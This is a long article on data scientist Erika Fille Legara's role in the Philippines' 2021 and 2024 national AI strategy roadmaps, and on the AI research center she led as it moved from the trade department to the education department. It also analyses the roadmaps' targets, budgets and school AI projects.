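# Erika Fille Legara and the Philippine national AI roadmaps, 2020–2026

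## The first roadmap, 2020–2021: Legara's part and what the plan asked for

Filipino data scientist Erika Fille Legara and her colleague Christopher Monterola prepared the research and framework for the National AI Strategy Roadmap, the Philippines' first national plan for artificial intelligence. The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) launched the roadmap on 5 May 2021. Three years later, DTI set up the Center for AI Research, with Legara as its managing director (DTI, 2024).

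Legara trained as a physicist at the University of the Philippines and then spent almost six years in Singapore, where she worked at the state research agency A*STAR, modelling crowding on the city's trains. In an interview for Asian Scientist's *Asia's Rising Scientists* (2022), she said she was proudest of this work because policymakers had found it useful. She returned to the Philippines in 2017 to direct the country's first graduate program in data science, at the Asian Institute of Management (AIM), a business school. She held the Aboitiz Chair in Data Science there. According to the school's profile, *Prof. Erika Fille T. Legara*, the National Academy of Science and Technology named her an Outstanding Young Scientist in 2020.

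A national AI roadmap is a government's plan for what ministries, companies and universities should do to prepare for AI and profit from it. It is not legally binding. In the launch program, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Roadmap* (2021), the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) justified having a roadmap on the grounds that AI could help or hurt a country depending on how well prepared it was, that routine jobs would disappear, and that governments would have to deal with privacy and ethics. The department also had a more specific motive. Call centers and other outsourced office work are a mainstay of the Philippine economy, and in a press release for the launch, DTI (2021) quoted trade secretary Ramon Lopez as predicting that data processing and AI services would be the "next high-value service-winner" after outsourcing.

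### The commission

DTI had started work on the roadmap before it hired anyone from AIM. Parrocha's *Gov’t crafting AI road map to improve PH productivity* reports that the trade undersecretary, Rafaelita Aldaba, told an economic briefing, apparently in July 2019, that "a few people" had already made a very broad roadmap and that she wanted a task force of seven agencies to refine it. On 7 November 2019 she signed an agreement with Monterola and Legara, who presented their framework for formulating the roadmap at the signing, according to The Philippine Star's *DTI taps AIM for A1 roadmap* (2019). The agreement was a contract for an "AI Roadmap Study", according to Newsbytes.ph's *Gov’t starts crafting PH roadmap for artificial intelligence*. The two were to analyse how AI would affect the country's industries and workforce, and to recommend policies.

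In October 2020, Lopez told business partners that DTI was developing the roadmap with AIM's help and had held interviews and focus groups across the country. He hoped to start carrying out the roadmap by 2021 (DTI, 2020). The focus groups included more than 30 executives and founders from the three main island groups, a fairly small sample for a plan meant to cover farming, factories and services.

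Legara wrote on her website, in *AI Roadmap for the Philippines*, that the government had tapped her and Monterola "for crafting the AI roadmap" and that they would also help set up the task force. At the launch, Lopez described their role as helping DTI write the plan. In the speech as published by DTI, he thanked the two for "research and analyses in preparing the Roadmap" and for helping the department put together its pillars, dimensions, strategic imperatives and tasks. The published roadmap names no authors, and in its staff newsletter DTI (2021) presented it as a joint effort of many agencies under DTI's lead. By both Legara's and Lopez's accounts, the structure owes a great deal to her and Monterola, but neither account shows how the two divided the work.

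AIM's influence is clear in DTI's *National AI Strategy Roadmap* (2021). Under one task, universities would place students in companies, and the roadmap gives AIM's own data science degree as the example. It cites 25 projects that the partner companies and other stakeholders valued at USD 40 million in 2020 and USD 10 million in 2019. DTI called this "a promising undertaking that government could support and promote". The valuations are weak evidence that the model would work elsewhere, because they come from the program's partners and the program was Legara's.

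### Two pillars, four dimensions, seven imperatives, 42 tasks

The two pillars come from the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries by the news company Tortoise Media, which has three: investment, innovation and implementation. DTI dropped investment as a separate pillar, reasoning that writing a national strategy already counts as investment and that the tasks would involve spending anyway. Innovation means research and development, which builds a country's future AI capacity. Implementation covers the use of AI and the skills, infrastructure and rules it requires.

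The plan divides its subjects into four dimensions. Research and development belongs to the innovation pillar, and the other three belong to implementation. The dimensions contain seven "strategic imperatives", broad goals that group the 42 tasks.

| Dimension | Strategic imperative | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Digitization and infrastructure | Build a robust connected and networked environment | 1–5 |
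| Digitization and infrastructure | Improve data access and data value extraction | 6–12 |
| Research and development | Master and push the boundaries of AI | 13–15 |
| Research and development | Accelerate innovation with AI | 16–27 |
| Workforce development | Transform education and nurture future AI talents | 28–34 |
| Workforce development | Upskill and reskill the workforce | 35–39 |
| Regulation | Build an AI ecosystem "conscience" | 40–42 |

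DTI listed the agencies responsible for each task but gave no budget or deadline. Some tasks had little to do with AI. Under Task 2, the Department of Information and Communications Technology was to improve internet quality. In October 2020 the average fixed connection in the Philippines downloaded at about 27 megabits per second, against a world average of about 88. DTI wanted economic zones, government offices and universities to reach the world average, but its target for households was only 1 megabit per second, which was very low even then.

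Task 28 asks the Department of Education (DepEd), the Commission on Higher Education and the Department of Science and Technology (DOST) to teach data science throughout secondary school, and not only to pupils in science and engineering tracks. This was ambitious because very few institutions in the country trained teachers in the subject. DTI made teacher training a separate task.

Regulation got the fewest tasks, with three. One is about free competition and another about making business rules easier. The third, task 42, is to set up a committee of academics, human rights lawyers, ethicists and industry experts to act as "guardians" against the misuse of data and algorithms. DTI added related recommendations, including that the Philippines look at the European Union's requirements for trustworthy AI, such as human oversight and transparency. Still, the roadmap was a plan for industrial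 growth, and DTI's view of AI reflected the time. It used "AI" to mean systems that do one narrow job, such as sorting spam or predicting when a machine will break down.

### The proposed research center

Task 27, a single line in the roadmap, calls for a National Center for AI Research (N-CAIR), which DTI treated as central to the plan. The center would employ full-time research scientists and engineers to work on both AI methods and problems that companies brought to them. It would also house a national data center, a single place to store and exchange public datasets and some private ones, and a "research cloud" that would rent out computing power cheaply to academics and small firms. DTI took the idea for the cloud from a proposal that Stanford University researchers had made to the US government.

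Small firms were a large part of the argument for N-CAIR. According to DTI, micro, small and medium enterprises make up 99% of Philippine businesses and employ over 73% of the workforce. Most could not afford a data scientist or a laboratory. Lopez compared the center to a shared office. Instead of buying equipment, a company could bring its data to N-CAIR and get help with problems such as keeping produce from spoiling or predicting when a machine would need maintenance. He expected consulting work to sustain the center. Aldaba also argued that N-CAIR would help attract AI research by Google, Facebook and Amazon.

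It is less clear who would run the center. Lopez called it "private sector-led" in his speech. Monterola said that private companies would run it and that the aim was to make companies in the Philippines competitive, as Ibañez (2021) reported in the newspaper BusinessWorld. But in the roadmap, DTI gave the task to five government bodies, recommended starting with a government-funded program of hackathons and short research projects, and did not mention private leadership in the chapter on the center. Both accounts could be right if the state paid to start the center and companies took over later. However, Lopez did not explain in his speech who would provide the capital, and the small firms that most need subsidized help are not obvious customers for a center that has to support itself through consulting.

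The full BusinessWorld report, reposted by the Asian Institute of Management, lists five fields the center was to concentrate on for its first three to five years: agricultural technology and aquaculture, transport and urban science, smart manufacturing, healthcare, and disaster management. These fit the roadmap's sector chapters well. In agriculture, for instance, DTI proposed research on forecasting supply and demand, detecting crop and livestock disease, and advising farmers when to plant. Agriculture employed 26% of workers but produced about 10% of GDP, so there was a lot of room to raise productivity.

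### Measuring success, and paying for it

Monterola also told BusinessWorld how to judge the roadmap. He named internet speed and reliability, the country's place in the Global Innovation Index, education rankings, labor market efficiency and employment, and the number of new businesses with AI as a critical part of their products. The list in the roadmap is longer and in places more exact:

- The Philippines, 50th of 131 countries in the innovation index in 2020, should enter the top 30 within five years and the top three in Southeast Asia.
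- At least five recognized companies in technology, agriculture or manufacturing should set up in the country by 2023.
- New companies and local offices would count only if data and AI were critical to their products and they brought in at least USD 10 million a year.

Most of these measures could change for reasons unrelated to the roadmap. Many things affect internet speeds and school rankings, so the Philippines could have met several of the targets without carrying out any of the plan's tasks, or missed them despite good work. The company target is more closely tied to the plan, though tax law and wages also affect where multinationals go. DTI also proposed an index of whether AI investment saved lives or improved education, and whether the benefits reached every region, but the index did not yet exist.

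DTI recommended an AI Council of government, industry and academic members to steer this work. The Philippines was spending less than 0.2% of GDP on research and development, about USD 0.8 billion, and DTI suggested to the rest of the government that it add another USD 0.8 billion a year. The suggestion, which was not an appropriation, would have doubled national R&D spending but left it far below the 2% of GDP recommended by experts cited in the roadmap.

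### The 12% figure and the fear of job losses

The most widely repeated number was an estimate that AI could make Philippine GDP 12%, or USD 92 billion, larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. The projection comes from an October 2020 report on Southeast Asia by the consultancy Kearney and the investment firm EDBI, and it depends on companies and governments taking the right steps. DTI kept that condition in the body of the roadmap, writing that the gain would come "provided that favorable actions are taken". Lopez dropped it from his speech, and in the newsletter the claim had become that AI "can boost" GDP by 12%.

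If the 12% refers to GDP in 2030, the two figures imply an economy of about USD 770 billion, roughly twice the USD 370 billion that DTI gave as the country's GDP in the roadmap. The estimate therefore depends on a decade of strong growth as well as on AI. Kearney made it seven months before DTI published the roadmap, so it could not have estimated what the roadmap itself would add. The figure is a fair reason for a government to take an interest in AI, but it is not evidence for or against the choice of these 42 tasks.

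DTI cited an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, that machines could do 48% of Filipino employees' work. That is equivalent to 18.2 million jobs, including 6 million in agriculture and related sectors. The estimate describes what is technically possible, and DTI noted that a farm needs machinery and sensors before AI can run them. But it warned that younger workers faced a higher risk, and that the growth of freelance work through online platforms would weaken job security.

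At the launch, Lopez asked Filipinos who feared mass unemployment to see AI as an opportunity. He said the structure of the workforce would change and "newer, better, and higher-income jobs will emerge". He argued that AI would create more wealth than it destroyed, that new companies would form, and that the transition itself would need workers. He proposed retraining for people who lost their jobs along the way. But he did not estimate how many new jobs there would be or give a reason to think that a displaced rice farmer would get one, and wealth can grow while the people who lose their work stay poor. The roadmap gave this problem more weight than the speech did. Under task 39, agencies are to identify the jobs most vulnerable to automation and map the skills that need upgrading. Under task 21, they are to use research partnerships with industry to count the jobs lost, created and changed.

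### The launch and its reception

Legara and Monterola had twenty minutes at the online launch to present the plan. They went through its structure and explained what AI could do in agriculture, manufacturing, government and healthcare. DTI summarized this as a joint presentation, so it is unclear which of them made which point. Monterola alone made the remarks to BusinessWorld about private management and measures of success.

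Legara described what she herself saw as the obstacles in two interviews on other subjects. In an interview about AIM's new degree, published as PTV News' *Introducing data science as ‘future’ of policy making in PH*, she said that people in advanced societies would regard data science as common sense, but that the Philippines "hasn't arrived at this point yet". DTI listed the same problem first among the roadmap's barriers to AI, saying that many organizations did not know what the technology was and so would not pay for it. Eight months after the launch, when Asian Scientist asked about the biggest adversity in her research, Legara named "the lack of a data-sharing culture", and added that she had met it in Singapore as well as at home. This suggests a difficulty for the plan's seven tasks on data. If institutions in a country as well equipped as Singapore were reluctant to share, building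 a data center would not by itself persuade Philippine hospitals and airlines to put their records in it.

Reactions on the day were friendly and mostly about N-CAIR. Rey Untal, head of the outsourcing industry's association, called the center the most tangible initiative in the roadmap and urged the government to "go full blast" in establishing it, according to Manila Bulletin's *PH to establish AI research center* (2021). Untal saw too few chances for professionals to upgrade their skills, and he hoped that joint programs with the center would move the industry into more valuable work. Tirso Ronquillo, president of Batangas State University, also wanted the center sooner. His university already ran a technology park for startups, and he asked for government help with its infrastructure.

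Within three weeks, the Manila Bulletin raised doubts in an editorial, *Leveling up to AI* (2021). It praised DTI's enthusiasm but pointed to India, an old rival in outsourcing that was already the world's fourth-largest producer of AI research papers. Indian investors had put an estimated USD 1.2 billion into AI deals between 2015 and 2019, and American financiers had invested another USD 858 million in Indian companies. By DTI's own figures, the Philippines had invested less than one US cent per person in AI in 2019, while Thailand had invested 37 cents. The newspaper thought the government would have to win over industry, universities and the public, and persuade investors that Filipino talent was an advantage other countries could not easily match.

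## The second roadmap and the Center for AI Research, 2021–2024

In August 2021, three months after the launch, trade secretary Ramon Lopez told the Nordic Chamber of Commerce of the Philippines that he still hoped to incorporate the research center before the end of the year, according to The Philippine Star's *DTI eyes AI research center by year-end* (2021). He hoped AI would one day bring in foreign exchange, as outsourcing (USD 26.7 billion in 2020) and Filipinos working abroad (USD 33.2 billion) did. The government was starting the center, but he wanted companies to run it because he thought private management would make it nimbler and keep it going "even if we are no longer here".

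### Two refused budgets

The center did not open under Lopez. His successor, Alfredo Pascual, and undersecretary Rafaelita Aldaba defended DTI's 2024 budget before a Senate committee on 3 October 2023. The proposed budget again had no money for the center, which DTI now called the Center for AI Research (CAIR), according to the Inquirer's *DTI’s AI research hub still unfunded in 2024 nat’l budget, says exec* (2023). DTI had asked for PHP 200 million two years in a row for a building, salaries and supercomputers. The Department of Budget and Management (DBM) rejected the request both times, and Aldaba did not tell the senators why.

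Partner companies had provided a building for the center in San Pedro, south of Manila, but DTI could not make full use of it without staff or computers. GMA News' *PH as AI 'center of excellence' among DTI's goals* identifies the companies offering space as UnionBank and Aboitiz, the business group that Legara's chair at AIM was named after. Meanwhile DTI was doing useful groundwork, running workshops and seminars on AI and forming a task force to help write rules for it. But two and a half years after the launch, the center, the most prominent project in the 2021 roadmap, had no researchers.

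Senator Loren Legarda wanted DTI to start training and research at once. If research had to wait for a building and then for computers, she said, it would not begin until 2025 or later, and by then the country's neighbors would be far ahead. Aldaba answered that DTI could not hire people or buy supercomputers without a budget. That was true of the full center, but in its 2021 roadmap DTI had recommended starting with hackathons and short research projects, which need neither a new building nor a supercomputer.

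Pascual also wanted a narrower center than the one in the 2021 roadmap, which was to serve academics as well as companies. His model was A*STAR, Legara's former employer in Singapore. "It supports industry, not academic research," he told the senators, according to Malaya's *DTI seeks add’l budget for AI center*. He wanted the center to serve small firms in particular, because large ones "can take care of themselves" by hiring consultants. He added that the Asian Development Bank (ADB) had offered a loan of USD 300–400 million, and that DTI was therefore considering making the center part of a larger "innovation hub".

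### Legara's talk on the education gap

Aldaba complained that she could not pay researchers. Legara, who was still teaching at AIM, told the ADB in 2023 that developing countries train too few people in AI, a problem that money for salaries would not solve quickly. The slides for her talk, *Bridging the AI Education Gap in Developing Countries*, list four things that a country needs and what usually stands in the way of each.

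- Trained educators are scarce, have little access to further training, and seldom teach AI across disciplines.
- Infrastructure is poor, with unreliable internet and no up-to-date laboratories.
- Experienced practitioners, who could mentor students, are few.
- Partnerships between universities and companies are hard to form, ties with foreign universities are limited, and programs do not line up with what the government is doing.

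The first item supports a point from the 2021 roadmap, in which DTI treated teacher training as a separate task. The last is more surprising from someone who had helped design a national plan, since such plans are largely meant to coordinate universities, companies and government. But Legara was describing developing countries in general and did not single out the Philippines. She cited AIM's data science degree as a success, noting that the rating firm Eduniversal had ranked it third in its field in the Far East in 2022.

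### What changed in the new roadmap

DTI launched the National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0) and CAIR at the same event on 3 July 2024. The OECD's overview, *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026), describes a structure very close to the first roadmap's.

| | 2021 roadmap | NAISR 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pillars | Innovation and implementation | The same |
| Dimensions | Infrastructure, research, workforce, regulation | The first three unchanged; "AI governance and ethics" replaces regulation |
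| Strategic imperatives | Seven | The same seven, slightly reworded |
| Tasks | 42 | 30 |
| Objectives | Five | Six, with responsible AI governance added |
| AI covered | Systems that do one narrow job | Generative AI as well |
| Experts on ethics | A committee of "guardians" against misuse | A committee to oversee AI use and compliance |
| Research spending | An extra USD 0.8 billion a year | 1% of GDP |
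| Research center | N-CAIR, which Lopez wanted companies to lead | CAIR, a unit of DTI |

The change is clearest in the objectives. Aldaba's slides on the first plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy for the Philippines*, list five: keep local industries competitive, choose where to invest, get government, companies and universities to do research together, prepare workers, and attract large companies. NAISR 2.0 keeps all five and adds a sixth, responsible governance. A lower task count does not necessarily mean a smaller plan, because DTI could have merged tasks as well as dropped them.

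Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, was the obvious reason for an update. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year and a half after the first roadmap. The technology matters more to the Philippines than to most countries because its outsourcing companies handle conversations and routine office work for clients. By the OECD's figures, that industry had over 1,300 companies and earned USD 35.5 billion a year.

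The renamed fourth dimension addresses a weakness that Aldaba acknowledged at the launch. She told the Philippine News Agency that ethics and regulation "were mentioned but the detailed principles were not identified" in the first plan. Under NAISR 2.0, DTI is to develop a governance framework with the privacy, intellectual property and competition authorities. Including the intellectual property office makes sense because companies train generative AI on other people's writing and pictures.

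DTI had already asked for an expert committee in task 42 of the 2021 roadmap, and the new proposal suggests that nobody had set one up in the meantime. The new committee would have more definite duties, which are to oversee the use of AI, ensure compliance and advise regulators. But it could ensure compliance only if Congress or an existing regulator gave it the power to do so.

DTI also launched the second roadmap without figures for what AI was supposed to add to the economy. Its earlier industry roadmaps had set targets for jobs, investment and share of GDP, and the first AI roadmap had numerical targets too. Aldaba said that the jobs, investment and GDP targets for AI would follow by the end of 2024, because "our AI direction is still broad".

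### Four obstacles and the 1% target

In its press release on the launch, DTI (2024) named four obstacles to the adoption of AI:

1. There are few examples of AI in use. According to the OECD's overview, this affects small firms most, since they have little local experience to copy.
2. Industries lack both people and equipment, including computing power.
3. Companies struggle to draw up data strategies, that is, to decide what data to collect and what to do with it.
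4. The law is uncertain, for example on intellectual property and on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people.

In 2021, DTI listed ignorance of AI as the top barrier. Ignorance is not among these four barriers, understandably, since chatbots were in the news in 2024, but a factory owner who had heard of ChatGPT might still not know what to do with sensor data. In *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science*, the center's deputy head, Sebastian Ibañez (2025), still listed "lack of awareness & understanding" among the critical barriers, next to high costs.

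The plan's remedies include teaching data literacy at every level of education, rewarding companies that retrain workers, and funding AI startups. If CAIR worked as intended, it would also help with the first three obstacles, because each project for a company would produce a local example and CAIR's staff could advise on data. It could do less about the fourth, which is for lawmakers and courts to address.

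The most expensive aim is to raise research and development spending from 0.30% of GDP to the 1% that UNESCO recommends. DTI's 0.30% figure includes spending by companies and universities as well as the government. Aldaba had already used the 1% benchmark in her slides on the first plan, along with a Southeast Asian average of 0.76%, so reaching 1% would have moved the country from well below that average to somewhat above it.

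Using DTI's 2021 GDP figure of USD 370 billion, the missing 0.7 percentage points come to about USD 2.6 billion a year, over three times the increase DTI suggested then. The economy had grown since, so the real gap was larger. In the press release, DTI gave no date for reaching the target and did not explain who would pay. DTI could not make the increase happen alone, since Congress sets the public budget and companies decide how much research to do.

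### Who wrote NAISR 2.0

Neither DTI's releases nor the OECD's overview credits Legara or any other individual with writing the plan, and none of them mentions Monterola. The OECD lists DTI and its Competitiveness and Innovation Group, which Aldaba headed, as the responsible organization. In its announcement before the launch, DTI (2024) credited the ADB with "support" but did not say whether this meant money, consultants or drafting.

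In 2021, by contrast, Lopez thanked Legara and Monterola by name for the research behind the plan. Whoever wrote NAISR 2.0, its pillars and imperatives come from the framework that the two had helped to put together. The OECD's overview also dates the consultations for NAISR 2.0 from 2019, when DTI commissioned Legara and Monterola, and so seems to count the groundwork for the first plan as part of the second. It mentions government agencies, universities, civil society, and companies in farming, manufacturing and services, including some from the Visayas and Mindanao. Legara may have contributed to the update, but the only role that DTI publicly gave her at the launch was head of CAIR.

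### The center as it opened

CAIR began with six named staff. Legara was chief AI and data officer, and Ibañez was her deputy. The data scientists were Jose Marie Antonio Minoza, Alvin Alon, Sebastian Felipe Bundoc and Christian Villarin. Money20/20's speaker biography, *Dr Erika Fille Legara*, also lists her as a board member of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation.

DTI cited the Tatak Pinoy ("Proudly Filipino") Act as the mandate for both the center and the roadmap. The president had signed the act, an industrial policy law, in February 2024 to encourage companies to make more sophisticated, higher-quality products. CAIR was one of several programs that DTI ran under it. Aldaba told the Manila Bulletin in May 2024 that the center would share a 1,000-square-meter floor in Makati, Metro Manila, with DTI offices, a model factory for smart manufacturing and desks for startups. It was to move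 later to a planned "National Innovation Gateway" at the University of the Philippines in Quezon City.

Pascual planned two projects for the government and two for companies for the rest of 2024, according to the Philippine News Agency (2024). DTI announced that CAIR, which had six people, was looking at AI tools from Amazon Web Services to improve public services, first in healthcare and then in agriculture. It was also talking to AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI program, about joint research on problems of Southeast Asian industries. ABS-CBN's *PH sets up first AI hub for training and research* reported that early research would cover how businesses could cope with AI and how it would affect employment, and that the center would also train workers.

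Pascual wanted CAIR to start earning money from research contracts that same year. He expected it to support itself eventually, "so we can minimize the subsidy that we require from the government". The technology site NoypiGeeks reported that Aldaba expected it to do so within three years.

Lopez had also counted on consulting income, but he had wanted companies to lead from the start. Under Pascual, the government owned and funded the center and chose its head, while companies took part as clients and partners. This settled who would provide the initial capital, which Lopez had left open, but it made the center dependent on the department's priorities and secretary, which he had wanted to avoid. Within a year, CAIR had moved from DTI to the Department of Education.

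The need for income probably also affected whom the center would serve. In 2023 Pascual had told the Senate that large companies could look after themselves. By May 2024 Aldaba was saying that CAIR was open to large companies and multinationals, and she hoped to bring in Microsoft, Google, Meta and NVIDIA as partners. DTI did not explain how it would keep these richer clients from crowding out small firms. It also did not mention in its launch releases the national data center or the cheap "research cloud" it had wanted in 2021.

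### How much money CAIR had

Press reports gave different budgets for the center. The Philippine News Agency reported PHP 70 million for two years, and the Manila Bulletin reported about PHP 75 million out of an initial PHP 350 million for the Tatak Pinoy Act. ABS-CBN reported that DTI had received an additional PHP 350.5 million "to fund CAIR".

The largest figure is almost certainly the budget for the whole act. In May 2024, Pascual described "around P350 million" as DTI's 2024 budget for implementing it, Tabile reported in BusinessWorld. Senator Juan Edgardo Angara, who co-wrote the law, said at the same briefing that the money was "going to be spread out" and would partly pay for a secretariat. ABS-CBN's own report also supports this reading, quoting Pascual as saying that CAIR's first funds would come from "part of the allocation". NoypiGeeks printed both PHP 350.5 million and PHP 70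 million without connecting them.

That leaves PHP 70–75 million for CAIR. The two lower figures could be the same money, rounded differently or trimmed between May and July. It is unclear whether the money was meant to last one year or two. In the 2024 budget law, as published by DBM, the projects listed for DTI's central budget include PHP 100 million for a "Creative and Innovation Hub" but no separate line for CAIR or Tatak Pinoy. Congress passed that budget before the Tatak Pinoy Act became law, so the money was probably part of a broader item.

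Seventy million pesos was then about USD 1.2 million, roughly a third of what DTI had asked for in a single year. It was enough to hire a few data scientists and rent some computing power, but not to buy the supercomputers Aldaba had described to the Senate.

Sources also disagree about the size of the ADB loan for the future building. NoypiGeeks put it at PHP 400 million, but in 2023 Pascual had spoken of USD 300–400 million, more than forty times as much. One of the two figures may be in the wrong currency, or the larger loan may have been for much more than a building.

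### Official reception

Arsenio Balisacan, head of the National Economic and Development Authority (NEDA), the government's economic planning agency, endorsed the roadmap at the launch. In the published text of his speech, *Message of Support* (Balisacan, 2024), he said that the Philippines could gain PHP 2.6 trillion a year if businesses adopted AI. (The Philippine News Agency reported this as PHP 2 trillion.) He gave no source for the PHP 2.6 trillion, then about USD 44 billion, which was less than half of the USD 92 billion that DTI had quoted in 2021. Neither estimate measures what the roadmap itself would add.

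Balisacan also named customer service among the areas where generative AI could create the most value, and presented this as an opportunity for the country. But if the technology lets a foreign bank answer its customers without a call center, much of the value will go to the bank, and the Philippines will lose the contract. He did say that displaced workers would need retraining and expected the roadmap to help make the transition fair.

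Along with his endorsement, he warned that public institutions had "limited internal capacities", which made it hard for them to oversee and regulate AI, and that the country's digital infrastructure was inadequate. In its press release the next day, NEDA (2024) kept his appeal for a law to make internet access cheaper but left out the remark about weak institutions. That remark is directly relevant to NAISR 2.0 because DTI assigns all 30 tasks in it, including the new work on governance, to government agencies.

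Business groups raised no public objections that summer. DTI reported "strong support" from technology companies at the launch. In August, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Philippines Unveils Enhanced National AI Strategy and Research Ambitions* (2024) relayed DTI's description of the plan to American companies without criticizing it.

### Legara at the European Chamber

A month after the launch, on 1 August 2024, Legara spoke at a forum on regulating AI held by the European Chamber of Commerce of the Philippines. The chamber's newsletter, ECCP (2024), lists her as CAIR's managing director and chief AI and data officer. She also read out a speech by Aldaba, and in BusinessWorld's report it is not always clear whether a quotation comes from Legara's own remarks or from Aldaba's speech.

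It was certainly Aldaba who expressed the hope that digitization would let businesses and consumers "fully leverage the benefits of a digitally ready and AI-ready future". The newspaper attributes to Legara the statement that the upgraded roadmap covers generative AI, "recalibrates our strategic actions" and addresses ethics and governance. DTI had used nearly the same words in its announcement before the launch, so this statement too probably comes from the prepared speech. It is poor evidence of what Legara thought of NAISR 2.0.

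The rankings discussed at the forum included one by the Descartes Institute that put the Philippines 82nd of 124 countries for digital preparedness, with a score of zero for digital skills. Another put the country first in the world for interest in AI, based on internet searches. Legara said that such numbers were useful to schools and government because they show what "we're lacking". They are a reasonable starting point, but a score of zero probably marks the bottom of a scale, and a school can't use it to decide which skills to teach first.

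On jobs, she said that the rush to digital work during the pandemic had "revolutionized" job structures by creating new occupations and widening the skills that older ones require. Monchito Ibrahim of the National Innovation Council was more worried, telling the same audience that automating repetitive work in factories, data entry and transport raised concerns about unemployment and inequality. The two views are compatible, since new occupations can appear while data-entry clerks lose their jobs. DTI had asked CAIR to study, among other questions, how many Filipinos were affected in each way.

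## The center's move to the Department of Education and the new national strategy, 2025–2026

Alfredo Pascual stepped down as trade secretary on 31 July 2024, four weeks after he opened CAIR, and Cristina Roque succeeded him. The center then moved from DTI to DepEd, which relaunched it as the Education Center for AI Research (ECAIR) on 20 February 2025, with Legara still in charge.

### Why the center moved

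Education secretary Sonny Angara told reporters at the launch that the center seemed to be "no longer a priority" at DTI, according to Chi in *'This is the future'*. "So I said, we can use it for educational purposes," he added. As a senator, he had co-written the act that paid for CAIR.

Two months later, Roque gave a different reason. She said that "research does not belong to the DTI" and that DepEd had the expertise, according to Malaya's *DepEd to host PH Center for AI Research* (2025). The two reasons are compatible, because a secretary who thinks research is another department's job is unlikely to make it a priority. But Roque's reason departed from DTI's own plan. In slides from June 2025, Ibañez, the center's deputy head, listed the agencies responsible for each of NAISR 2.0's seven imperatives. DTI appears under five, including both on research, while DepEd appears only under the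 one on education. If the problem was that DTI is not a research agency, DOST would have been the more obvious department to take over the center.

Legara said little publicly about the move. At the launch she thanked Angara for "adopting" the center and said that if AI was to drive national progress, it had to transform "how we teach, how we learn, how we make decisions". "Adopting" suggests that the center needed a host institution, but she did not say whether she had asked for the move or would have preferred to keep working with industry.

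The handover continued after the launch. On 15 April 2025, at DTI's head office in Makati, Roque gave Angara ten high-powered laptops that DTI had bought with Tatak Pinoy money, according to the Daily Tribune's *DTI donates high-powered laptops to DepEd* (2025). They were worth PHP 2.6 million, according to Tabile's *DTI donates computer equipment to support DepEd programs promoting AI* (2025). DTI said the equipment would help with the "full transfer" of the center.

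### From industry to schools

Pascual had wanted CAIR to do research for companies and eventually support itself with the fees. ECAIR works mainly for DepEd. Its website describes ECAIR as "funded and housed by" the department, and a DepEd regional office calls it the department's "in-house data analytics office". Neither description mentions commercial contracts. The center no longer had to look for paying customers, but small firms lost the help that DTI had promised them. Roque said only that DTI would keep exploring AI applications for them as it "recalibrated" its strategy.

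The change was less abrupt than the new name suggests. Chi reported that Legara's team had begun designing tools for pupils' health before the transfer. In June 2025, Ibañez was still presenting a vision of the Philippines as a destination for "top-tier multinational companies", although all seven projects in his slides were for schools. Several of the original staff stayed on. Ibañez and the data scientists Jose Marie Antonio Minoza and Sebastian Felipe Bundoc spoke for ECAIR at a forum that month, according to the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, a government think tank (PIDS (2025)).

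In its release on the launch, DepEd (2025) also promised to make the country Southeast Asia's hub for AI in education through a partnership with the region's organization of education ministers. Representative Roman Romulo, who chaired the House committee on basic education, called AI the future but told DepEd not to lose sight of "reading, reading, reading". He also hoped the newcomers would help the department collect better data, which has been much of ECAIR's work since then.

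### What the projects do

DTI and DepEd announced in April 2025 that the center would roll out seven tools in June. By September it had handed over two, at least in part, according to the Manila Bulletin's *AI in Philippine education* (2025). SALIKSEEK uses generative AI to answer staff questions about education data. TALINO maps what schools lack, so that private donors can see where to help. LIGTAS combines satellite and weather data to show which schools face floods, landslides or extreme heat, but a prototype was not due until the end of the year. ECAIR was also working on SABAY, which screens pupils for dyslexia and speech disorders.

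SIGLA, the best documented project, screens kindergarten pupils for malnutrition. Teachers normally measure and weigh each child by hand. According to EdTech Hub, a British-funded organization that helped with the pilot, teachers using SIGLA take a single photo, and computer vision software estimates height and weight. About one in five Filipino children under five is stunted, meaning too short for their age because of long-term undernourishment, so a quick and reliable test would be valuable.

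By around November 2025, the team had collected data in only one of the pilot's ten schools in Metro Manila. Karl Satinitigan, who worked on the pilot for EdTech Hub, explained that ECAIR had support at the top of DepEd but did not know the approval procedures lower down. Many officials were not sure whether the team belonged to the department. These problems resulted directly from the move from DTI. EdTech Hub paid for part of the work while approvals were pending, and the team finished all ten schools by March 2026.

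By then ECAIR had shown SIGLA to President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and DepEd wanted to extend it at once to about 20,000 schools. ECAIR argued for starting with 100, partly because of the cost of storing children's photos securely. That was sensible, given how hard it had been to work with ten schools. Satinitigan said the next round of data collection might start in August, in remote areas and places with severe malnutrition. He did not report how closely the software's estimates matched measurements taken with a scale and measuring tape, the most important result for a screening tool.

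The most quoted result from SIGLA is a reduction in the time teachers spend typing in pupils' health data. DepEd said in December 2025 that this had fallen from about 3.75 hours a year to 1.87, according to GMA News' *DepEd uses AI to fix data, leadership gaps* (2025). GMA News reported no outside check of DepEd's figures and no explanation of how the department had timed the teachers. DepEd credited the reduction to a cleanup of inconsistent records. The photo tool cannot have contributed much, since the pilot had barely begun.

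Two months later DepEd said that SIGLA saved about 34,000 teachers an estimated 60,000 hours a year, according to the Manila Bulletin's *DepEd showcases Filipino-led AI innovation at global education summit* (2026). This is probably the earlier result in another form, since 1.88 hours multiplied by 34,000 is roughly the same total. At the same summit, ECAIR's governance and delivery lead, Elmo Domino Jose, said that AI was saving "millions of hours of our teachers' time". For the total to reach two million hours, ECAIR's other tools would have to save more than thirty times as much as SIGLA.

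DUNONG automatically produces the results of the national qualifying examination for school heads, which DepEd had paid outside contractors to process. It also shows the department's training academy which skills candidates lack. DepEd put the saving at about PHP 5 million in 2025 and reported that 4,410 candidates had passed that year. The number of passes is a poor measure of the software, because it depends on the candidates and the pass mark, but it was far below the more than 24,000 vacancies DepEd had for school leaders.

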